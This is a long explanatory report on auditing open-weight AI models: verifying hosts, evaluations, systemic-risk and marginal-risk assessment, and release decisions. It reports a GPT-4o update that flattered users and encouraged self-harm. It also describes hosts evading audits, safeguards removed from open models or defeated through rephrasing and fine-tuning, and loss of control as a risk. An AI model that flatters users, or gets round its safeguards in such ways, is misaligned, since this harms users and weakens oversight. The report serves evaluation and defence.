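A flagged copy may be no worse than the trusted one. In the coding test, differences in wording explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), another method for comparing hosts with a trusted copy, found little connection between its measures and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. To find out whether a host lowers a test score, an auditor has to run that test on both the hosted and trusted copies.

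Later methods try to reduce the resources the check needs or make it harder to evade. A dishonest host could recognise an auditor's odd or repeated prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore proposes asking the host each question only once. The auditor generates many replies to the same question from the released weights and ranks the host's reply among them. Across many questions, the ranks should be evenly spread if the models are the same.

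*Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit that needs no copy of the weights. The audit sent hosts on OpenRouter 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each, and compared each host's answers with those of other companies hosting the same model. It scored 96 hosted copies of 13 open models and cost $7.20 in total. This method would miss a fault that most of the hosts share.

Compression is hard to detect from text alone, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). A model's exact probabilities for each word reveal it much more reliably, but the host has to supply them. Special hardware can also certify which weights and software a host is running, if the host agrees to use it.

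Even a clear difference between a host's copy of a model and the reference copy can have a harmless cause. *DiFR* (2025) reports that copies of Llama 3.1 8B from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the paper's reference copy than other hosts' copies did, but notes that a different chat template could be the reason. DeepInfra had passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests a year earlier. An auditor should therefore give the date of any verdict on a host and state which reference copy was used.

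### Developers' checks on hosts

In its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI publishes its own tests of companies that host its Kimi models. In the results for 15 November 2025, Moonshot's own service made 1,958 requests to use a tool and the copy hosted by Fireworks made 1,703. Every request from both was in the correct format, so checking only the format would have missed the difference.

In 2026 Moonshot released a wider set of six checks. One confirms that the host enforces the right settings. The others cover reading text in images, other visual questions, mathematics with very long answers, tool use and programming. Long answers expose memory bugs and compression damage that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, or 240 chip-hours. At $2 an hour per chip, it would cost about $480, far more than Gao and colleagues' test, but it gives more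 information about what has gone wrong.

Moonshot uses its own service as the standard for correct behaviour, and because it sells access to its models, it gains if customers distrust other hosts. An independent auditor can avoid relying on Moonshot by running the public weights as the reference, but the auditor's software can also have bugs. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer had to debug vLLM, a popular program for running models, to try to match Moonshot's results on tool use.

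### A government evaluation of GLM-5.2

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026 on its own cloud servers instead of using a hosting company. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them with the settings that the developer, Z.ai, recommends. It used a compressed version with 8 bits per weight because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version to customers.

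To check its set-up, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026. This is a sensible precaution, but CAISI does not state how closely the scores had to match. Its GPQA-Diamond score of 91.4% has a standard error of 2 points, so the check could have missed a loss of several points from compression.

CAISI then ran nine capability tests and combined the results into one number per model. The calculation gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

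One objection to CAISI's method is that such a lag depends largely on the choice of tests. In its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI found the model about two months behind the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek had reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. However, it gave equal weight to five subjects, and only one of the nine tests covered abstract reasoning. The single lag figure does not show that DeepSeek's model scored below Opus 4.6 on that test (46% against 63%) but above it on all three mathematics tests.

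Limits on agents' work may also affect models unequally. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, counting output in full, new input at 23% and all input at 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and processes 10 million in total, mostly by rereading its own history, uses 492,000 weighted tokens. A model that works in many small steps could run out of tokens before it finishes. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, tools and limits.

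For the capability tests, CAISI also used versions of the American models that the public can't get, with some safeguards switched off. That is reasonable for measuring the most a model can do, but it may overstate what an ordinary customer gets from those models.

CAISI also has an interest in the result. NIST announced its 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models with a statement that the Department of Commerce would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". That interest doesn't make the scores wrong, and outsiders can check many of them. Eight of the nine capability tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment are public, as are the model's weights. CAISI keeps the ninth test, PortBench, private so that developers can't train on it. Its results are the hardest for outsiders to confirm, but also the least likely to reflect contamination.

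## Assessing systemic risk

By rerunning a developer's tests, an auditor can confirm what a model scores, but not whether its release could lead to large-scale harm. To judge that, the auditor has to predict what many strangers, some of them hostile, could do with the weights. The assessment runs in this order:

1. Name the threat: who could cause what harm, and how.
2. Measure whether the model has the capability that the threat requires.
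3. Compare the result with what existing tools already allow.
4. Test what the model can do after someone alters it.
5. Estimate how many people and organisations the model will reach.
6. Judge how well the available defences would hold.
7. Decide whether, when and how to release the model.

A developer can take all seven steps before release. An outside auditor usually gets the weights when the public does, and can influence the release decision only if the developer shares them earlier. An assessment after release can still help hosting companies and deployers, and inform the decision about the next model.

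### Why release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that was downloaded more than 3 million times a month in 2025. If OpenAI had found a serious fault in that model, it could have taken down the download page, but existing copies would have kept working. At 3 million downloads a month, the model would be downloaded about 1.4 million times before someone found a fault two weeks after release, although one user can account for many of those downloads.

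A developer that releases its weights also loses the means to limit harm while people use the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards as weaknesses appear. In a letter supporting open weights, Microsoft (2026) concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

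Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can't undo an open release. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote this framework with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. This is a reason to wait when the evidence is unclear, but researchers, small companies and people defending computer networks have to do without the model in the meantime.

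### Naming the threat

The EU's legal definition of systemic risk is too broad to test directly. The Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, narrows it to four priority risks. The descriptions below follow *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026).

| Category | The risk |
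|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model makes attacks or accidents of these kinds easier |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems |
| Harmful manipulation | Someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting |

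None of the four covers systemic risk in its second sense, many systems failing together, so an auditor has to assess that separately.

Each category is still too broad to test. The auditor needs to specify an actor, a target, and what the actor can't yet do. Suppose a gang of fraudsters already has bank accounts to receive the money and a list of Italian pensioners, but nobody who writes good Italian. The auditor should then measure how convincing the model's Italian messages are, and can ignore its mathematics score.

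Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups: ordinary users, who run what others have made; skilled developers with a single machine; professional engineering teams; and organisations with resources comparable to the model developer's. An auditor can't assess these groups separately, because a professional team can alter a model and republish it for ordinary users to download. The auditor should therefore assume that any change the most skilled group can make to the model will be available to the large number of ordinary users.

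### The Systemic Risk Index

Hundreds of public benchmarks measure behaviour that bears on one of the four categories, but it is hard to tell what their scores mean together. Emmerson and colleagues combined 19 of them into the Systemic Risk Index, which they published in September 2026 with results for 18 models. They first matched each benchmark to a specific harm and each harm to a category. They then tested every model on 1,188 items in three stages:

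1. The original wording. These results don't count towards the score, because a model may have memorised a public test.
2. Four variations that keep the original intent. They change the wording, the level of formality or the framing, or ask the model to reconsider its first answer.
3. A realistic scenario, in which the same request appears among invented workplace instructions and documents.

A higher score means safer behaviour. The average score weights stages two and three equally, while the worst-case score averages the model's lowest result on each item. Across the 18 models, the worst-case score was 14.8 to 36.6 points below the average score. Six of the models are shown below.

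| Model | Weights | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 83.5 | 65.9 | 17.6 |
| GLM 5 | Open | 82.9 | 61.4 | 21.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 60.3 | 30.8 | 29.5 |

Gemma and the small Llama model have the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is 14 points lower. Someone who can try several phrasings would get harmful answers from Llama on many more topics.

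Random lapses can explain part of the fall from the average score to the worst-case score. If a model behaves well 90% of the time and its lapses are random, it will average 90 over five versions of a request but behave well on all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Adding more versions would lower the worst-case score further without any change in the model. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 5 would have fallen to about 52 if its lapses were random. It fell only to 73, so its failures were concentrated on particular requests, which its developer could investigate.

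The variations don't always test the same thing as the originals. A reviewer compared 96 of them with their originals and judged that 83% preserved the harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. Seven of the nine developers in the index have their lowest score in manipulation, and faulty rewriting may be part of the reason.

The index mainly measures how willing a model is to do harm. To take account of how able it is, users can move a slider that combines the safety score *s* with a general capability score *c*, both out of 100:

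score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *w* is the weight on capability. With *s* = 80 and *w* = 0.5, a model with a capability of 50 scores 63, and one with a capability of 70 scores 49. The formula treats all capability as a risk, so a model loses points for getting better at translating poetry just as it does for getting better at hacking.

The more serious limitation for open-weight models is that the index tests each one as the developer released it. On worst-case score, gpt-oss-120b ranked fourth of the 18 models, just ahead of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol. But anyone can alter gpt-oss-120b, and its score describes only the version an ordinary user will encounter, not the versions an attacker could make. Readers may miss such limits. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it does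 not represent.

### Marginal risk

A model that can help someone do harm adds little risk if that person could already get the same help elsewhere. The harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible is its marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out a framework for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024):

1. Identify the threat: which attack, by whom, against whom.
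2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how often the attack happens and succeeds without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Gather evidence of how much open models add to the risk, given those tools and defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

In the Italian fraud example, suppose that for every 10,000 messages, the gang finds 30 victims without AI, 50 with models that anyone can already download, and 56 with the new model. The marginal risk of releasing the new model is 6 victims per 10,000 messages, so a report that gave only the 56 would overstate what the release changes. If banks stop half of all fraudulent payments whichever model wrote the message, the marginal risk falls to 3.

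The result depends on the baseline. Compared with a world without AI, the new model adds 26 victims instead of 6. Closed models are hard to use as a baseline because their developers can refuse requests and ban accounts. If a closed model writes equally good Italian but its developer usually catches fraudsters within a day, the fair comparison is with what the gang could get from the closed model in that day.

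Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with existing tools.

Tse and colleagues also raise the objection that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose developers release a model whenever it adds less than 10% to the risk from the models already available. If each new model adds 8%, every release passes, but after nine releases the risk has roughly doubled (1.08⁹ ≈ 2.0). An auditor can detect this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on 1 January 2025.

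The comparison with the fixed baseline shows whether the whole series of releases has added too much risk, which no single developer controls. It doesn't determine what the ninth developer should do, because the other eight models are already public and withholding the ninth would prevent only the last 8%. Comparing the ninth model with current tools shows how much difference its release would make.

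### Altered-model tests

An altered-model test evaluates a model after the kinds of change that users can make to it, to find out how dangerous it could become. Testing only the model as released can miss this danger because its built-in safeguards may not hold. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the security group FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

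Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known example of such a test, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*. Before the release, they trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared these versions with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous capability.

The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" capability level. OpenAI concluded in the model card that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level in either field. It also assessed marginal risk and found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing, unaltered open model came close to the altered gpt-oss.

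OpenAI ran the experiments itself but asked outsiders to criticise the method. One of them, the evaluation group METR, made 17 recommendations. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted nine and at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. METR also pointed out that the verdict depended heavily on a single biology test, ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of four on which scores had not passed the baseline. An auditor reading such a study should check which test decided the result and how far the score was from the threshold.

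The study covered only parts of two of the Code's four categories, and did not try to measure manipulation or loss of control. Its result shows only what one skilled team achieved with the methods of mid-2025, and people can later apply better methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist. OpenAI used its own advanced training software, so few outsiders could have done much better at the time.

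Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues reviewed 16 technical reports, looking for four safeguards besides ways to trace the models. Ten cover model families among the most downloaded of 2025, and six cover image or video generators.

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Filtering or choosing training data for safety | 8 |
| Training the model to resist later alteration | 0 |
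| Altered-model tests | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace the model and its derivatives | 0 |

An auditor can't give credit for an unreported test, but should ask about it before writing that the developer ran none.

A larger review from the research organisation RAND found much the same. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly evaluate open-weight models with methods designed for closed ones. They proposed four criteria for evaluations in proportion to the particular risks of open weights, and applied them to 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none. Stephen Casper is an author of both reviews, so they are not fully independent.

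Claims that a model resists alteration also need outside testing. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of examples of hostile training, but outside researchers usually break the same defences with far less. Developers tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

### Estimating reach

The same model does more harm if more people use it. Suppose one user in 10,000 tries to commit a certain crime, and the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%. With a million users, 100 people try, and the model leads to one additional successful crime. With 50 million users, it leads to 50.

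Before release, the auditor has to estimate the number of users from other evidence, such as the number of downloads and derivatives of the developer's last model, the licence, and the hardware the new model requires. Altering the largest open models takes so much computing power that they are a risk mainly in the hands of well-resourced groups, as Tse and colleagues argue. They say the same of running the models, but that can be cheap. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. At the developers' advertised prices, one such run would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, renting a model this way leaves records with the hosting company, which may notice the misuse.

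### Correlated failure

Reach creates a different risk when many organisations use the same model for the same kind of decision. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject the same person 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If an auditor finds that all three reject the same person 5% of the time, the ratio of observed to expected failures is

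0.05 / 0.001 = 50

Among 100,000 good applicants, 5,000 can't get a loan anywhere, instead of 100.

The auditor should report the joint failure rate together with its ratio to the rate expected if failures were independent, because the highest possible ratio depends on the error rate. If three lenders each wrongly reject the same 10% of good applicants, the ratio reaches its maximum of 100 (0.1 / 0.1³). If they each wrongly reject the same 30%, the maximum is only about 11 (0.3 / 0.3³), although 30% of good applicants are then rejected by all three.

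A high ratio doesn't prove that a shared model is the cause, since some cases are hard for every model. Suppose a tenth of the applicants have unusual finances, and three unrelated models each fail 79% of them and 2.3% of everyone else. Each model's overall error rate is again 10%, and all three fail the same person about 5% of the time. The auditor therefore needs to run three models of similar accuracy and separate ancestry on the same cases for comparison. If their ratio is also about 50, replacing the shared model with three different ones would help very little.

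An organisation that buys models from two companies may get much less independence than it expects. *OSReward* (2026) compared 27 models as judges of whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs from the same model family averaged 0.731 and pairs from different families 0.709. The best judges, regardless of developer, had trouble with the same hard cases.

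Open-weight models also gave similar advice on cancer treatment in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), where every pair of models had a concordance above 0.77. The most accurate model scored only 0.325, so much of that agreement was probably on poor answers. The paper suggests that similar training data and safety training may be the cause, but does not test this.

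Neither study reports how often several models failed together compared with chance. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured this in *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), which introduced the ratio of observed to expected failures. They found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Building on the same underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers had adapted it. An auditor who discovers that three products share an underlying model therefore has a reason to measure how often they fail together, but can't assume that the rate is high.

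To measure joint failures, the auditor needs every deployer's decisions on the same cases. Competing lenders rarely share applicants' files, but an auditor who can query all three products could send each the same 1,000 invented applications. If their errors were independent, all three would reject about one good application in 1,000. If the joint failure rate were 5%, all three would reject about 50, so a test of this size can distinguish the two cases.

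Correlated failures may last longer with open weights. The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every customer at once, but Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open model works only where deployers install it. However, a bad update to a closed model can also reach every customer at once, while users of open weights can keep the old version. Tse and colleagues say they have seen no substantial evidence that open release worsens systemic risks more than closed release does, so they leave such risks out of their framework, although they list correlated failures in it under accidents.

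### The lag between open and closed models

If a dangerous capability appears in closed models first, people can prepare before open models have it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, wrote in 2024 that the capabilities of closed models were a good indicator of what open models might do later. The lag between the two is therefore a rough measure of how long people have to prepare.

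AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

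Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects that research group's estimates for several abilities, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall performance | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall performance since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
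| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The estimates differ too much in method to show whether open models' lag is growing or shrinking. Open models seem further behind on private tests, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in CAISI's evaluation, perhaps because developers can prepare for public ones. Defenders should still plan for the shorter estimates, because preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late.

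The useful warning time is shorter than the lag between closed and open models, because testing takes up part of that lag. Suppose a testing institute needs a month to examine a new closed model and publish the results, and hospitals then need four months to replace vulnerable software. If the lag is seven months, the hospitals finish two months before an open model catches up, but if it is four months, they finish a month after.

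An average lag also can't predict when open models will match a sudden advance. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A lag of 4 to 7 months would put open models at the same level between August and November, but AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump. In October, Epoch AI placed the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3, level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. If Epoch AI counted back from August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the model had not yet matched the April models.

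### Judging the defences

Some defences work only while the developer controls access. Programs that screen requests and replies can protect well-meaning users of an open model, but anyone who runs the weights can switch the screening off. Refusals in the model itself are not much stronger, and AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences, because users can't reactivate knowledge that a model never had. But a filtered model can still use a dangerous document if someone gives it one. The results also seem to depend on how the developer filters the data. Filtering succeeded in experiments with biology, but Casper and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective for gpt-oss.

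For many threats, the defences that matter are outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for, banks can delay suspicious payments, and software makers can repair flaws faster. The auditor should test these defences against what the model can do. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six versions, at about $1,000 each. A software maker that publishes its fixes days before delivering them can no longer assume that attackers will need longer than that to exploit the flaws.

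Open weights help defenders as well as attackers, since a hospital or a small software company can run the same model on its own systems to look for flaws. Whether the release makes people safer overall depends on which side adapts faster, so an auditor should count the gains to both.

### Deciding before release

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even for altered versions, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer limits access, for example by sharing the model only with approved researchers or offering it only as a hosted service while tests continue. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The boundaries depend on an overall judgement about where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. The framework gives no formula for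 combining these factors, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones. An auditor can at least check whether the developer wrote down its boundaries before seeing the test results.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk that people could use it for harm as well as good. Approved security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai offered wider access through its own service and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A year earlier, its report on GLM-4.5 had mentioned none of the five safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. A staged release can give defenders some time with the model before attackers have it and give the developer a chance to change its mind, but the Firefox result shows that it doesn't remove a dangerous ability.

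People also disagree about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes opening advanced models only where developers can responsibly manage the risks, so a developer that can't show this would have to wait. Under a marginal-risk approach, the same lack of evidence may count in favour of release, because nobody has shown that the model adds any harm. An auditor should say which rule a conclusion relies on, because finding no evidence of added risk supports release only under the marginal-risk approach.

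Tse and colleagues recommend the most thorough evaluation, including an outside audit, for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and only light checks for those well below them. This saves effort on harmless models, but the amount of testing then depends on a standard that keeps changing. If closed models make another jump like the one in April 2026, an open model could match the April models, whose abilities prompted international warnings, and still get only light checks because the new leaders are far ahead of it. The framework's red lines, which are fixed limits on particular abilities, would catch that model.

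## Measuring effects after release

A risk assessment predicts what people will do with a model. Once the model is public, an auditor can try to compare the prediction with what happened, but most of the evidence is indirect, and no one has all of it.

### Why public files don't show effects

A model's files don't record how it is used, and people can run them on machines that nobody else observes. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) reports that one member of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, calculated that processing 8 billion tokens on their own machine cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosting company. The only outside trace of that processing may be a single download.

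When people use hosted copies of an open model, each hosting company has records of only its own customers, and each deployer has records of only its own users. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) point out in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that no single hub can supply data on the use of open models. The developer of a closed model can see its own traffic but may not publish what it learns. Wan and colleagues found that the use and impact of models are among the topics AI companies disclose least about.

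Derivatives often have new names, and a business that builds a product on one may never mention the original model. If a newspaper reports that an insurer's chatbot gave dangerous advice, a search for "Qwen" won't find the story even if the chatbot runs on a Qwen derivative.

The harm from an error also depends on how the deployer uses the model. If Apertus gets a date wrong in a parliamentary transcript, a journalist may have to print a correction. The same error in a tax notice could get a resident fined, unless an official checks the translation first.

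Each kind of evidence covers part of this.

| Evidence | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files | How much people use the copies they have |
| Derivative counts | Published models whose uploaders named the parent | Private and undeclared derivatives, and how many people use each one |
| Hosting companies' traffic | Tokens passing through one company | Private machines, other hosts, and the number of people affected |
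| Surveys and forums | What people say about their use | People who don't answer or post |
| Incident databases | Events that someone made public | Unpublished events, and harm that builds up slowly |
| Police and hotline reports | Cases that someone reported or investigators found | Victims who don't know or don't complain |
| Court cases | Harm for which someone sued or prosecuted | Victims without money, proof or a known defendant |

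### Downloads and derivatives

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts every request for a particular file, usually a small configuration file, as a download of the model. This includes requests for the file's details that don't fetch the file itself. The download count therefore doesn't show whether anyone ran the model.

A model's download count can differ greatly from its actual use. Suppose a software company's automated test downloads a model 200 times a day for 30 days. The hub records 6,000 downloads, although nobody has used the model for anything. If a second company downloads the model once, stores it on its own servers and uses it to offer a service to a million people, the hub records only one download.

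Automated requests of this kind are common. Longpre and colleagues give OPT-125M as an example. Few people use this small model, but tests for vLLM, a program for running models, download it automatically. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, warn that tests and bots inflate download counts, especially for small models. In February 2026, six small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models Lambert and Brand tracked from six other developers, but the count doesn't show how many of those downloads came from people.

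The hub can also miss real downloads. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher reported that the hub counted downloads only after the publisher added a dummy configuration file unrelated to the model.

Longpre and colleagues had access to the hub's internal records, so they could count at most one download per user per day. In some analyses they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, which they attribute mostly to outdated software. In the example above, the daily limit would cut the automated test from 6,000 downloads to 30, but the company with a million customers would still count as one download.

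The counting rule can greatly change download totals. Lambert and Brand report 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 language models by March 2026, but elsewhere in the same report they put the total at over 3 billion. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds up to August 2025. The periods differ, but the daily limit probably explains part of the contrast.

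Counts of derivatives depend on similar choices. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it had more than five downloads and its uploader named a parent that they track. They leave out copies merely converted to run on home computers. Spam uploads still got past these filters and distorted the figures for June 2024. The counts also give a derivative with six downloads the same weight as one that runs a national chatbot.

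### Traffic through hosting companies

Hosting companies can measure how much people use a model after it is downloaded. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Open-weight models' share of that traffic grew to about a third by late 2025.

Developers rank differently by OpenRouter traffic than by Hugging Face downloads. In the year to November 2025, DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and Qwen models 5.6 trillion. On Hugging Face, Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, and Lambert and Brand describe DeepSeek as far behind. They also found that Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, although its Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026. Their data covered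 only the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was among the ten. Lambert and Brand's claim that all the available measures strongly correlate is fair for the general shift from American to Chinese models, but an auditor who wants to know how widely people use one developer's models could get opposite answers from the two sources.

Token counts are also a poor guide to how many people use a model. An agent that processes 10 million tokens on one programming task adds as much to the total as 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each.

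The study contains even less evidence about what people used the models for. Aubakirova and colleagues saw no prompts or replies. A program at OpenRouter had sorted about 0.25% of them into subjects such as programming or translation, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. Someone using a model for fraud would probably not agree. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without OpenRouter's help. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter as a measure because it covers a limited selection of users and models, skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere.

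### What users report

Forums and surveys can show why people choose open models. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, covering March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, selected much-discussed posts on relevant topics, and analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments by hand.

Members said they wanted privacy, control, low running costs and models that refuse fewer requests. They were put off by difficult installation and weaker performance. One ran a model locally for therapy work to protect patients' privacy. These reasons matter for measurement because people with sensitive data have the most to gain from running a model where no one can observe it. Members also thought misuse was a minor risk, since bad actors would exist anyway, but their opinions don't show how much misuse there is.

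The forum study can't show how common any of these uses is, because the posts come from enthusiasts and the most-discussed ones may be the most controversial. A survey of randomly chosen businesses could estimate how common each use is among businesses, but many employees don't know which model their software runs on.

Published research is another partial sample of how open models are used. Miller and colleagues reviewed 516 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open models and found 242 that needed the weights, for example to fine-tune a model or study its internals. Nearly 90% of the papers had university authors, so the sample leaves out almost everything businesses and private individuals do with the models.

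### Harmful derivatives in circulation

Harmful derivatives are easier to count than harmful uses, because people publish them. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted altered image models that people had made to produce fake pictures of real individuals. Their study had two main parts:

1. They collected data on every model on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads since November 2022.
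2. They took 15,349 variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads. They then labelled each by hand from its name and description. About 2,080 targeted identifiable people, and 96% of those targeted women.

Not all the targets were famous. More than 1,100 of the "Celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models.

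For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they judged each model's purpose from what the uploader wrote. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy". The share used to make sexual images could be much higher, because Civitai prohibited showing real people in a sexual context, which gave uploaders a reason to hide that purpose. The 14.9 million downloads don't measure the number of victims or images, since someone who downloads a model might make thousands of images with it or never open it. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that figures on the number of intimate images are unlikely to become available, because people run the models on their own computers.

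Two other studies counted language models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed.

| | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) | 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to March 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Models found | 11,598 among more than 700,000 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies |
| Evidence of use | 15,461 downloads per model on average | 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models |
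| Evidence of harm | None; the hub had flagged 16.5% as breaking its content policy | 25% of the programs classed as explicitly malicious |

The totals don't show that such models became rarer, since the larger total may include copies. The average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in all, is also misleading. One model alone had 2.6 million, so a typical model probably had far fewer than the average.

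Removals also distort such counts. According to 10a Labs, an account with 936 repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection. An auditor who repeated the count would therefore find fewer models, even if people were still using the copies they had downloaded.

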